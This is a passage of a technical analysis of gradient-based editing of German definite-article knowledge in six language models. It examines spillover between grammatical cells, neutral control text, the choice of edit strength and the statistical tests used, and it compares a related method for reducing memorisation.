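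The left-to-right models were less consistent, and their values for the same swap in other cells often clustered around zero. Drechsel and colleagues suspect that the added classifier is the cause. The sign of h is not enough to tell whether an edit will spill over, because the edit's direction comes mainly from the decoder's list Wd, which can differ from We. The relevant product is between the item's gradient and the edit itself.

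The other evidence comes from the decoder. Drechsel and colleagues took the 1,000 weights with the largest absolute values in Wd for each edit and counted how many any two edits had in common. They grouped edits by the words they swap. The group for "der" and "die", for example, contains one edit that changes gender in the nominative and four that change the case of feminine nouns. For each group, they reported the highest overlap between any two edits:

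| Model | Seven article groups, lowest to highest | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 56–92% | 27% |
| GBERT | 61–86% | 28% |
| ModernGBERT | 66–90% | 28% |
| EuroBERT | 72–95% | 51% |
| GermanGPT-2 | 84–96% | 52% |
| LLaMA | 82–92% | 48% |

The article groups average between 75% and 90% across the six models, and the control group averages 38.9%. All of these are far above chance, because two random sets of 1,000 weights from GermanBERT would almost never share even one.

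These figures are maximums, so they do not describe a typical pair. The figure for "der" and "die" is the highest of ten pairs, and it may come from two edits that both change the case of feminine nouns. The most informative pair in that group would combine a gender edit with a case edit, but the maximum does not show how much those two overlap. Four other groups contain only two edits each, so their maximum is the overlap of that one pair. These groups still average 75% to 80%.

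The overlap also depends on how many weights the comparison includes. It is usually high and fairly stable for small sets, often falls as less important weights are added, and approaches 100% when the sets include nearly the whole model. Drechsel and colleagues chose 1,000 weights because the overlap is still high and fairly stable at that size for most groups. The article groups' overlap stayed above the control group's at every size up to 10,000.

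### What the overlap can prove

Drechsel and colleagues take the shared weights as evidence against a strictly rule-based account, and conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. But a rule can also produce overlap. The two edits between "das" and "die" have no cell in common, since one is in the nominative and the other in the accusative, but they swap the same words and make the same grammatical change, from neuter to feminine. A model that represented gender once and reused it in both cases would also show this overlap.

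The control group provides a better contrast. Its four edits are among the feminine and neuter articles in the accusative and dative, which are four different words. The edit between "die" and "das" and the edit between "der" and "dem" both switch feminine and neuter, but they share no word. If the most important weights represented gender independently of the words, the weights for these two edits should overlap heavily. In GermanBERT, GBERT and ModernGBERT, no pair of edits in the control group overlapped by more than 28%, which favours an explanation based on words. The evidence is weaker in the other three models, where the maximum overlap is about 50%.

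A model that follows a rule could still have weights tied to particular words. It could first work out the gender and case, then look up the article for that combination. Three combinations would lead to "der", and all three might use the same weights in the final step that produces the word. An edit to those weights for the masculine nominative would then also affect the feminine dative, even though the model had identified both combinations correctly. This is a real possibility in BERT because it uses the same table of numbers to represent input words and to score output words. Some of the most heavily changed weights could therefore be the entries for "der" and "die".

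Overlap also doesn't measure the direction of change. Two edits could change the same 1,000 weights in opposite directions, and one might then undo the other's effect. The top 1,000 weights are also only part of an edit that changes millions.

Repeating an edit with the shared weights held fixed could test whether they cause the spillover. If the target still changed but the feminine dative did not, those weights would be responsible. Fixing the shared weights in the word table and those in the earlier layers in separate runs would help show whether the cells share only the production of a word or also the process that selects it.

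## Building neutral control data and choosing the edit's strength

The first-order estimate helps little in choosing alpha because it leaves out the nonlinear effects through which large edits damage a model. Researchers instead apply the edit at several strengths and check how well each edited model fills in masked words in neutral text.

### Three kinds of neutral text

Drechsel and colleagues made their neutral set from 300,000 German news sentences. Using spaCy, they removed every sentence with an article, another determiner (such as "kein", meaning "no") or a third-person pronoun. They also dropped sentences that were very short, were dominated by names, or contained "das", which can be a pronoun as well as an article. This left 9,570 sentences, about 3% of the original collection.

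Most German sentences contain an article, so the 3% without one are unusual. If an edit made the model worse at predicting nouns after articles, the neutral score would not fall, because no neutral sentence contains such a noun.

The set also still contains some gender and case marking, because the filters do not cover adjectives. When no article precedes an adjective, it takes an ending much like the article's. For example, "Bei starkem Regen fällt Unterricht aus" (in heavy rain, classes are cancelled) could pass the filters, although "-em" marks the dative just as "dem" does. An edit that involves "dem" might change the model's predictions there for grammatical reasons, and the neutral score would count this as damage.

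For the English debiasing edits, Drechsel and Herbold built BIASNEUTRAL from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. They removed sentences containing gendered words, words for the races and religions in the study, or any of about 40,000 listed names. More than 20 million sentences remained, such as "i really want to see you again, soon if you can". Testing on this set can reveal a general loss of ability on fiction, but not damage to how the model handles sentences about named people.

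The neutral dataset's size matters less than the number of sentences in each test. Drechsel and Herbold scored masked models on 10,000 sentences for the gender edits and 1,000 for race and religion, with about 15% of the tokens masked. If sentences average 17 tokens, 1,000 sentences provide about 2,500 masked tokens. At 60% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would be about two points either way, so the test can easily miss a small loss.

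A third kind of control uses the same sentences as the edit but masks different words. In "Alice explained the vision as best she could", a researcher could mask "vision" instead of "she". Drechsel and Herbold used such examples to check that the encoder gave values near zero for unrelated words. Such examples could also test an edited model for damage in the sentences where the edit has most effect. They are less suitable for measuring general ability, because the edited word is still in the input and may affect its neighbours. The masked word must also be unrelated to the edit. In "Der [MASK] schläft", the missing noun has to be masculine, so an edit to gender could affect it directly.

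The GRADIEND package can generate neutral data by excluding every text that contains a target word. In Drechsel and Herbold's example, the edit contrasts "he", "she" and "it" with "they", and the user also excludes "I", "we" and "you". Texts containing related forms such as "him" and "their" remain unless the user lists those forms too.

### The 99% rule

The German study's procedure for choosing alpha has four steps:

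1. Score the original model on the neutral set. For masked models, this language modelling score is the share of hidden words that the model fills in correctly.
2. Apply the edit at each alpha in a fixed list of positive values, and score each edited model in the same way.
3. Keep the values of alpha at which the model retains at least 99% of its original score.
4. Among these, choose the alpha that gives the target word the highest mean probability in the sentences that the edit is meant to change.

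The permitted loss is 1% of the original score, not one percentage point. A model that starts at 60% has to stay at or above 59.4%. If each of the 9,570 sentences had one hidden word, the model could lose 57 of its 5,742 correct answers.

For left-to-right models, Drechsel and colleagues use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower values are better, and the rule allows a rise of about 1%, for example from 20 to 20.2. This limit can be stricter than the accuracy limit, because perplexity rises when a model becomes less confident in many correct words, even if it still ranks them first and its accuracy stays the same.

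Drechsel and colleagues plot the trade-off for the GermanBERT edit mentioned earlier, in which the probability of "die" rose only up to a point. They trained this edit on the feminine nominative and dative. The neutral score drops as alpha grows, and alpha can range from zero to the value at which the model has lost 1% of its score. According to the caption, the chosen alpha maximises the probability of "der", but according to the main text, it maximises that of the target article, which is "die". The main text must be right, because an edit that replaces "der" should make it less likely, so maximising its probability would favour the weakest edit.

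In the debiasing study, Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and alpha. Instead of using a fixed limit, they multiplied each model's neutral score by a measure of how evenly it treated male and female names. A large gain in balance can therefore outweigh a loss of language ability. They found a "safe region" of moderate values where the bias changed while the neutral score stayed high.

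By default, the GRADIEND package selects the largest alpha within its limit. This usually gives the strongest effect, but if the target word's probability peaks before the limit, a smaller alpha would give a stronger effect.

The German study reports 42 edits, seven for each model. A larger alpha does not necessarily mean a larger edit, because alpha multiplies directions of different lengths. The only selected alphas are 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the list of candidate values was coarse. If an edit passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.5, the rule selects 0.2 even if the true limit is 0.49. Two edits can therefore end up at very different distances from their limits, and some of the difference between their effects may come from the list rather than the model. Results at several strengths would make such comparisons safer.

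### Using the same sentences twice

Drechsel and colleagues use the neutral sentences to limit alpha and then use them again as evidence that the edits caused no broad damage. But an edit can stay within the limit partly by luck, and reusing the same sentences would not reveal this.

Suppose an edit truly lowers accuracy from 60% to 59.3%, a loss of 0.7 points when the rule allows 0.6. Suppose it also changes whether the model is right on 4% of the hidden words, with some answers getting worse and others better. With 9,570 words, the measured loss has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the edit has about a 31% chance of passing. To be reasonably confident that the true loss is within 0.6 points, a researcher would need a measured loss below about 0.26 points.

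A simple remedy is to split the neutral set, choose alpha on one half and report the damage on the other. The bias in the German study is probably small because the researchers chose only one number from a short list. They also measured how much the target article's probability changed in neutral text, which played no part in the selection, and ran a separate benchmark on four of the six models.

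Another weakness of accuracy is that it measures only the net change in correct predictions. An edit that breaks 200 correct predictions and repairs 150 wrong ones lowers accuracy as much as one that breaks 50 and repairs none.

### Similar shifts on neutral text and on the target

For GermanBERT's nominative edit from "der" to "die", the change in the probability of "die" is about as large on neutral text as on the target:

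| Text | Delta P of "die" | Cohen's d | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative (target) | +0.04 points | 0.30 | p < 0.001 |
| Neutral | +0.05 points | 0.01 | not significant |

Only Cohen's d and the p-value distinguish the two rows. Dividing delta P by d gives the standard deviation, which is about 0.13 points for the target and roughly 5 points for neutral text. The neutral-text figure is uncertain because 0.01 is rounded, but it is at least 3 points.

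"Die" therefore seems to be a plausible word in some of the neutral gaps. For example, the standard deviation would be 5 points if the model gave "die" a probability of 50% in one gap out of 100 and almost zero in the rest. A five-point rise in that one gap would then raise the mean by 0.05 points. In the masculine nominative sentences, "die" is nearly always very unlikely, so a rise of 0.04 points is large compared with the usual variation.

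This is evidence that the edit affected its target more consistently. But the low d for neutral text comes partly from the few gaps where "die" was already likely, and it does not show that the edit left the other gaps unchanged. The mean change in log-probability would be a fairer comparison because it measures how much the edit multiplied the probability of "die" in each gap.

Drechsel and colleagues do not state which words they masked in the neutral sentences, and they define an article's mean probability as though the masked word were an article. The earlier debiasing study masked about 15% of tokens, and Drechsel and colleagues may have done the same. The choice matters because "die" could easily fit in front of a plural noun but not in place of a verb.

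### Testing for the absence of a change

A result that is not significant may mean that there was no change or that the data were too noisy to detect one. An equivalence test instead assumes that the change is not negligible unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would still be negligible. The test then has to reject both a true change above the margin and one below its negative. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits.

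Drechsel and colleagues do not report an equivalence test, but their figures are enough for a rough one on the GermanBERT edit. This test assumes one gap in each of the 9,570 sentences and a standard deviation of 5 points, and it treats the measurements before and after the edit as two separate samples. The 90% interval for the change on the neutral data is then about −0.07 to +0.17 points, so the edit would pass with a margin of 0.2 points and fail with a margin of 0.1. On these assumptions, a rise on the neutral data four times as large as the rise on the target is still consistent with their data.

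A better analysis would compare each gap before and after the edit, which removes the variation between gaps and usually gives a much narrower interval. Some of the study's p-values are much smaller than the rough calculation would produce, so its own test may have compared gaps this way, or it may have used several gaps per sentence.

The choice of margin can decide the result, so the researcher has to justify it before seeing the data. One option is a fixed fraction of the effect on the target. A tenth of that effect would be 0.004 points here, and the edit would fail because the measured neutral change is larger. The 99% rule also contains a margin, but it applies to the measured score without accounting for uncertainty.

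A change can also be both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero. In EuroBERT, an edit from "der" to "des" changed the probability of "des" in neutral text by an amount that rounds to 0.00 points, with p below 0.001. The edit probably had an effect, but one small enough that it would pass an equivalence test with any ordinary margin.

### Neutral shifts in the six models

Drechsel and colleagues write that changes on neutral text are mostly non-significant. This is true of GermanBERT, GBERT and EuroBERT, but across all six models 26 of the 42 edits produced a significant shift:

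| Model | Edits with a significant neutral shift (of 7) | Largest shift in points | Largest d, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ModernGBERT | 6 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| EuroBERT | 3 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

In the two left-to-right models, most or all of the edits cause significant but tiny shifts on neutral text. These shifts are also hard to compare with the effects on articles, because the article effects come from the added six-article classifier. The perplexity on neutral text has to come from the model's original output layer, and the neutral shifts probably do too.

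ModernGBERT fails the neutral control most clearly. Two of its edits raised the probability of "die" by an average of 1.26 points in text without articles. These edits were still fairly selective, since they shifted their targets by about 11 and 14 points, but the neutral shifts are larger than most of the target effects in the other models. The only ModernGBERT edit without a significant neutral shift used an alpha of 0.001 and also barely changed its target.

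All of these edits passed the 99% rule. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the model's first choice. If "die" rises from 1% to 2% in a gap where the correct word has a probability of 70%, the model's answer stays the same. An edit can therefore pass the rule even if it makes "die" more likely almost everywhere.

Such a rise could occur without broad degradation if the edit made "die" more likely regardless of context but left the model's other knowledge intact. Measuring other words in the same gaps would again help distinguish the two, since broad degradation would also change how likely those words are relative to one another.

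### Other contexts that need the same word

A control set without the target word cannot show whether the model still uses that word correctly elsewhere. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues tested this directly in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026). Their method, OVE, stops left-to-right models from reproducing passages of training text. It picks a word in the passage and finds internal units that help predict it. It then changes the numbers these units add to the model's internal state to make the word less likely.

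For each word an edit targeted, Hakimi and colleagues collected up to 20 other contexts in which that word comes next. They took these from a pool of about 30,000 sentences and excluded any that shared six consecutive tokens with the passage. Among the contexts where the original model had predicted the word correctly, they counted how many predictions became wrong after the edit.

In the model OLMo-7B, edits with at most five updates broke 19.3% of the correct predictions, and edits with at most 20 updates broke 53.3%. REVS, an earlier method, broke 4.1%. With the five-update edits, average accuracy on each of three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 points, so these benchmarks did not reveal the large side effect on the edited words.

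This control measures spillover rather than broad degradation. The German study has a similar control in its other cells with the same article, but its main tables report how much "die" rose there, not how many correct predictions of "der" the model lost. The study also excluded some useful contexts, such as "der" in genitive plurals ("das Spielzeug der Kinder", the children's toys) and "der" as a relative pronoun. An edit that replaces "der" in the masculine nominative should leave both uses unchanged.

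### Changes in the whole distribution

Accuracy reflects only the most likely word, and delta P follows only one chosen word. Hakimi and colleagues also compared the probabilities of all words before and after each edit, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all words of P(before) × log(P(before) / P(after))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so changes in different sentences cannot cancel out as they can with delta P.

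If an edit swaps the scores of "ein" and "mein" in the earlier vocabulary of "der" (84%), "ein" (11%), "mein" (4%) and "die" (0.6%), the model still ranks "der" first and the probability of "die" stays the same. Accuracy and the delta P of "die" therefore show no change, but the KL divergence is about 0.07.

Hakimi and colleagues calculated the divergence in 20 random contexts for each edit. The table compares the results with the damage to other contexts for the edited words:

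| Model | Method | Correct predictions of edited words lost | KL divergence in random contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | OVE, up to 5 updates | 19.3% | 0.0004 |
| OLMo-7B | REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 |
| SmolLM-360M | OVE, up to 5 updates | 5.5% | 0.051 |
| SmolLM-360M | REVS | 5.6% | 0.014 |
| Llama 2 7B | OVE, up to 5 updates | 4.3% | 0.002 |
| Llama 2 7B | REVS | 12.4% | 1.06 |

In SmolLM, the two methods did almost the same damage to the edited words, but OVE changed random contexts nearly four times as much. In OLMo-7B, OVE broke almost a fifth of the predictions of edited words while hardly affecting random contexts, so both effects need to be measured. The very high divergence for REVS in Llama 2 may partly reflect poor settings, some of which did not suit the model's smaller vocabulary, but it was still 0.69 with adjusted settings.

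For the German models, a researcher could calculate the divergence in neutral text twice, once over all words and once after leaving out the six articles and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. If the first value is high and the second is low, that would mean the edit mainly changed the probabilities of the articles.

### A random change of equal size

Another control replaces the edit with a random change to the same weights. If both have similar effects, the learned direction adds nothing.

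Random edits are a fair control only if they are as large as the targeted edits. Hakimi and colleagues applied their rule to randomly chosen units in the same layers. This suppressed almost none of the passages and broke at most 0.06% of the correct predictions of edited words. But they matched the number of updates, not their size. Under their rule, the size of an update depends on how much the unit already raises or lowers the word's score, which is usually much less for a random unit. The random edits may therefore have been harmless partly because they were small.

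The number of updates is generally a poor guide to how far an edit moves the weights. After 100 successive edits to OLMo-7B, OVE with five updates per edit had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS, even though REVS uses about 75 times as many updates.

For a GRADIEND edit, a researcher could draw a random number for each weight and scale the resulting vector to the length of alpha × dec(h). Matching the length within each layer would be better, since the same total change may do more damage in some layers than in others. Shuffling the edit's own values within each layer would preserve both that layer's length and its mix of large and small changes. The researcher would need several random versions to see how much the results vary.

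A random change of the same length as the real edit is a weak control. A random direction is almost at right angles to every item's gradient, so a small random change should have almost no effect on any word. If the real edit moves "die" more than the random change does, this confirms that the edit's direction matters, but the shift in related cells could still come from damage to the model.

Matching the random change to the real edit by damage rather than length gives a harder test. The researcher increases the random change until the neutral score falls as much as it does under the real edit, then measures "die" in the feminine dative. General damage could explain the shift if "die" rises as much as it did with the real edit, but spillover is the better explanation if "die" rises only with the real edit.

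The German study includes no random weight changes. In their later comparison of many GRADIEND directions, Drechsel and Herbold also had no null controls, so they treat the patterns as hypotheses.

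## Measuring the shift on related items

After choosing alpha, the researcher compares the edited model with the original in every cell of the article table. Each edit gives 72 numbers, one for each of the six articles in each of the twelve cells. Anyone who looks for a pattern in them will probably find one, so it is better to write down which cells and articles should change, and in which direction, before making the comparison.

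### Three predicted patterns

Drechsel and colleagues consider three patterns. Under a local rule, only the trained cell changes. Under a general rule, the change follows gender or case into other cells. Under spillover, in their strict sense of the word, the same swap also appears in grammatically unrelated cells that use the same original article. For the edit from "der" to "die" in the nominative, this gives the following predictions:

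| Cell (correct article) | Local rule | General rule | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative (der) | "die" up, "der" down | "die" up, "der" down | "die" up, "der" down |
| Masculine accusative (den) | no change | "die" up, "den" down | no change |
| Masculine dative (dem) | no change | "der" up, "dem" down | no change |
| Masculine genitive (des) | no change | "der" up, "des" down | no change |
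| Feminine dative and genitive (der) | no change | "der" unchanged or up | "die" up, "der" down |
| All others | no change | little or no change | no change |

Under the general rule, the edit is a shift from masculine to feminine, so masculine nouns should take the feminine article for their case, and feminine nouns may take theirs even more reliably. Drechsel and colleagues count this kind of strengthening as consistent with the rule, such as a rise of "des" in the masculine genitive after the reverse edit, from "die" to "der".

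All three patterns predict the same change in the trained cell, so it can't distinguish them. The feminine dative and genitive cells are the most useful because the general rule and spillover predict opposite changes in "der" there.

Which cells are informative depends on the edit. Another edit in the study swaps "der" for "die" between the feminine genitive and accusative. If this edit also changes the feminine dative, the reason may be grammatical. Feminine nouns take "der" in both the dative and the genitive, so a model could treat the two as a single case. A change in the masculine nominative is better evidence of spillover because that cell shares neither gender nor case with the feminine genitive.

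The edit might also make "die" more likely before every noun, a possibility the table leaves out. "Die" would then become more likely in the feminine dative even if the change had nothing to do with "der". Cells where neither article is correct, such as the neuter nominative, can test for this. The study's heat maps include those cells, but its tables of effect sizes cover only the neutral text and the three cells that use "der".

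### Comparing the same sentences before and after

For each cell, Drechsel and colleagues calculate delta P from the test sentences with exactly one hidden article. They also report Cohen's d and the result of a permutation test.

The sentences are the same before and after the edit, so every measurement has a partner. The study's version of Cohen's d ignores this, because it divides the mean change by the pooled variation among sentences. A paired version divides it by the variation among the changes themselves:

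paired d = mean change / standard deviation of the changes

If the probabilities vary equally before and after the edit, and r is the correlation between the two sets, then

paired d = pooled d / √(2 × (1 − r))

A weak edit barely changes most sentences, so r is probably close to 1. At r = 0.99, the paired d is about seven times the pooled d. At that r, the nominative edit's d of 0.12 for "die" in feminine genitive sentences in GermanBERT would become about 0.85, rising from below Cohen's threshold for a small effect to above his threshold for a large one.

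Both versions of d are legitimate, but the pooled version divides the mean change by the spread of probabilities among sentences, while the paired version divides it by the spread of the changes. Suppose the probability of "die" varies among sentences with a standard deviation of 1 point. One edit raises it by 0.1 points in every sentence, and another raises it by 2 points in one sentence out of 20. The mean change is 0.1 points and the pooled d is about 0.1 in both cases. The paired d is about 0.23 for the second edit and infinite for the first, because the first edit's changes do not vary. The share of sentences in which the probability rose would be a simple additional measure.

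The pooled d can still give some indication of how evenly a large effect is spread across sentences. One edit to ModernGBERT raised the probability of "dem" in feminine dative sentences by 27.06 points, with a d of 1.02, so the pooled standard deviation was about 26.5 points. If "dem" was close to zero in all these sentences before the edit, its standard deviation afterward must have been about 37 points. The maximum for a mean of 27% is 44 points, reached if "dem" had a probability of 100% in 27% of the sentences and zero in the rest. In that case, "dem" must have become very likely in some sentences and hardly changed in others. Sorting the sentences by noun would show whether the same nouns account for most of the large changes.

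A permutation test can also use the pairing, by randomly swapping "before" and "after" within each sentence. An unpaired test shuffles the labels across all sentences. Drechsel and colleagues do not state which they used, but one of their results suggests they used the paired test. In LLaMA, the nominative edit has a d of only 0.04 in the feminine genitive. With the 3,881 test sentences in that cell, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.08, but they report p < 0.001.

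### Correcting for many comparisons

If an edit had no effect at all, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 3.6 significant results among 72 tests. Drechsel and colleagues correct for this in their heat maps with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among those called significant. For m tests and a limit q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
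2. Compare the first with q/m, the second with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and call it and all smaller ones significant.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.20, with q = 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Without a correction, four would be significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with q/m, would leave only one.

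The correction matters little when most tests give very small p-values. In the heat map for GermanBERT's nominative edit, 55 of the 72 changes are significant after correction. If the procedure covers those 72 tests, the threshold for the largest of the 55 p-values is 0.038, not much below 0.05. Across the six models, about 80% of the changes in the heat maps for this edit are significant.

Under a strictly local rule, only two of the 72 numbers should change, those for "der" and "die" in the masculine nominative. Statistically significant shifts in the other numbers are weak evidence against such a rule, because even tiny shifts are often significant with this many sentences. The direction and size of the shifts are more useful for comparing the three patterns.

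### The nominative edit in six models

The table shows how much the nominative edit changed the probability of "die" in the three cells that use "der", in percentage points, with the pooled d in brackets.

| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 (0.30) | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.12) |
| GBERT | 0.13 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.14) | 0.01 (0.11) |
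| ModernGBERT | 10.67 (0.69) | 7.28 (0.52) | 3.09 (0.38) |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 (0.60) | 0.48 (0.21) | 0.25 (0.11) |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.05) |
| LLaMA | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.04) |

"Die" rose in both untrained cells in every model, as spillover predicts, but the size of the increase relative to the trained cell varied greatly between models. In ModernGBERT, the increase in the feminine dative was about two thirds of that in the trained cell, while in EuroBERT it was less than a tenth.

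Across all seven edits and six models, the new article became more likely in all 84 measurements from untrained cells that use "der", and each increase is significant at the 5% level. The only shift that isn't significant is in a trained cell, for a LLaMA edit from "der" to "des".

Only 13 of the 84 shifts reach one percentage point, and 10 of those are in ModernGBERT. Drechsel and colleagues attribute the small effects to the strict limit on alpha and note that a looser limit might reveal more generalisation.

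The paper also states that effects are usually strongest in the trained cell. Measured in percentage points, this is true of 25 of the 42 edits, with four ties after rounding. It holds for six of the seven edits in both GermanBERT and EuroBERT, but for only three of seven in each left-to-right model.

### Larger effects and exceptions

In GermanBERT, the edit between the feminine accusative and genitive had the clearest spillover. It raised "die" by 1.85 points in the trained genitive cell, 1.40 in the feminine dative and 0.66 in the masculine nominative. A merged feminine case could explain the dative result, but not the nominative one. In GermanGPT-2, the same edit had almost equal effects in the three cells (1.27, 1.31 and 1.08 points), so the training cell hardly seems to have mattered.

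In GBERT, the edit between the feminine accusative and dative had the largest effect. It raised "die" by 4.20 points in the trained dative cell, and by 0.70 in the masculine nominative and 0.45 in the feminine genitive, neither of which was trained. This edit was much more selective than the ones in GermanGPT-2.

The largest shifts are in ModernGBERT. The edit that raised "dem" by 27.06 points swaps feminine and neuter articles in the dative. It also raised "dem" by 7.15 points in the masculine nominative and 2.17 in the feminine genitive. A rule that turned feminine nouns into neuter ones would not put "dem" before a masculine subject. "Dem" also rose in neutral text, but by only 0.83 points, so a general preference for the word can't explain the whole shift.

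LLaMA has the smallest effects, but its three edits from "der" to "die" are surprisingly alike:

| Trained cell | "Die" in masculine nominative | "Die" in feminine dative | "Die" in feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Feminine dative | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Feminine genitive | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The results are nearly the same whichever cell the edit was trained on. The edit trained on the feminine genitive even had its smallest effect on that cell. The change therefore looks tied more to the words than to a cell. However, the added classifier may contribute, because a small shift in the averaged outputs it takes as its input could favour "die" in many sentences at once.

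### Where "des" becomes more likely

The edits to "des" complicate the idea that only the word matters. One of them swaps "der" and "des" between the masculine nominative and genitive. All three cells in the table below use "der", so an effect tied only to that word should be about equally strong in each:

| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative |
|---|---|---|---|
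| GermanBERT | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| GBERT | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.57 | 2.62 | 0.11 |
| EuroBERT | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In five of the six models, "des" rose more in the feminine genitive than in the trained cell. "Des" is always genitive, so it has the right case there but the wrong gender. In every model except GermanGPT-2, the feminine dative changed much less.

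Different starting probabilities are a likely explanation. Suppose "des" begins at 1% in feminine genitive sentences and 0.01% in masculine nominative ones. If the edit multiplies the odds of "des" by 1.3 in both, its probability rises by 0.3 points in the genitive but only 0.003 in the nominative. The edit would then be specific to the word rather than the case, and the probability would rise more in the genitive because the original model already gave "des" a higher probability there.

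This sensitivity could come from a grammatical rule or from contexts that were common in training. A genitive article often follows another noun, as in "das Auto der Frau", and a model could learn that "des" is common in this position without representing case. With either explanation, delta P mixes the effect of the edit with the model's predictions before the edit. The change in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), would separate the two better because it would be equal in the two cells of this example.

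### The full grid

Drechsel and colleagues also plot the changes in all 72 combinations of cell and article as a heat map for each model. For the nominative edit, the maps partly match the general rule. Some cells that should change under the rule stay about the same or move in the opposite direction, and some changes appear where no grammatical rule predicts them. Spillover correctly predicts the direction of change in most of its cells, but the maps do not fit unrestricted spillover either. The researchers describe the result as a mixture of rule-like effects and effects tied to particular words.

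A mixture is compatible with many results, so it is a weaker conclusion than any of the three original predictions. Counting how many directions each pattern predicts correctly, compared with about half for random guessing, would make the comparison more precise, especially with separate counts for the cells where the patterns disagree.

The colour scale runs from −0.1 to 0.1 points in the GermanBERT and LLaMA maps, but from −20 to 20 in the ModernGBERT map. The same shade can therefore stand for a change 200 times as large in ModernGBERT.

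The general rule fails most clearly for "der" in the feminine dative and genitive. The paper describes LLaMA as the only model that does not show an "increase" in the probability of "der" in these two cells. Drechsel and colleagues presumably mean a decrease, because they present the cells as evidence for spillover, in which "die" replaces "der", whereas an increase would support the general rule. The figures for "die" support this reading. In ModernGBERT, "die" gained 7.28 points in the feminine dative, and if the model was already confident in the correct article, most of that gain must have come from "der".

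On this reading, "der" did not fall in LLaMA, which Drechsel and colleagues take as a possible sign that larger models memorise less. But "die" rose in LLaMA's feminine dative by roughly two thirds as much as in the trained cell, a larger share than in three smaller models, GermanBERT, GBERT and EuroBERT. ModernGBERT also goes against the trend. It is the second-largest model, with about one billion weights, but has the largest spillover in percentage points.

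The heat maps also show what the researchers call transitive spillover. Cells that share an article as well as a gender or case often change together, even if the edit does not involve their article. For example, the edit from "die" to "der" in the nominative raised "des" in both the masculine and the neuter genitive, although a shift towards masculine explains only the masculine increase.

### The case for memorisation

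In all six models, the nominative edit affected cells with a different gender and a different case. This is the best evidence for Drechsel and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely partly on memorised associations. In the four masked models, d was also much higher in those cells than in neutral text, so broad degradation is not a good explanation. The encoder's similar responses to the same swap in different cells and the overlap in the most heavily changed weights also support this conclusion. Drechsel and Herbold later compared edits to a multilingual BERT model, averaging over three training runs, and again found higher overlap among German edits that swap the same words.

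This spillover is good evidence that the model does not keep each combination of gender and case fully separate. It is weaker evidence for memorisation, which usually means storing particular contexts, such as "Hund" going with "der" in the nominative. If the model stored every context separately, an edit trained on "der Hund" should have little effect on "der Frau". But the effects spread across many sentences with different nouns. The model must use some of the edited weights for all these sentences, and the word "der" is the most obvious thing they have in common.

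The results therefore support a connection through the word more directly than they support memorisation. A model with such a connection could still use a rule, if it identified gender and case correctly and then produced "der" with the same weights in all three cells. The results for "des" fit this account fairly well, because the models still seem to distinguish genitive from dative contexts after an edit tied to a word.

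In their discussion of limitations, Drechsel and colleagues also argue that if models do not learn a system as small and regular as the German definite articles by rule, they must memorise more complex systems too. This does not follow, because the six articles are among the most common words in German. A model sees each of them in a huge number of contexts and may manage well without a rule. A system with thousands of rare forms would be much harder to memorise, so a rule would be more useful there.

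### A coarse edit or a mixed representation

Spillover may also come from GRADIEND itself, if the method cannot limit an edit to the targeted cells even when the model represents them separately. GRADIEND learns a single direction, and its identity pairs do little to prevent changes elsewhere. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, report that they did not search for better training settings because they built on existing frameworks. Other settings might have produced more selective edits.

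The differences among the models are some evidence against this explanation, since the method produced a quite selective nominative edit in EuroBERT. But the edits also differ in strength and in how well their training worked, which confounds the comparison.

A more direct test would apply GRADIEND to a model whose mechanism is known. A researcher could build a small network that calculates gender and case and then looks up the article, with separate weights for each gender-case cell. If GRADIEND produced spillover in this network, spillover in GermanBERT would not be evidence against its using a rule. A second network could share weights among cells with the same article, and a third could store separate noun and article combinations. Comparing the three would show which mechanisms GRADIEND can distinguish.

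### How much wrong labels could explain

Labelling errors can make a local edit look as if it spilled over. In the hand-checked sample, 20 of the 25 articles labelled masculine nominative were correct, and 1 of the 23 labelled feminine dative was actually masculine nominative. If an edit affected only true masculine nominative articles, the measured effect in the feminine dative would be about 5% of the effect in the trained cell.

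For EuroBERT's nominative edit, that would mean a rise of 0.40 points in the feminine dative. The reported rise is 0.48, so wrong labels could account for most of it. For ModernGBERT, the same calculation gives 0.58 points, far less than the reported 7.28. GermanBERT's edit between the feminine accusative and genitive also has more spillover in the masculine nominative than wrong labels would explain, with 0.66 points measured and 0.08 expected from the error rates.

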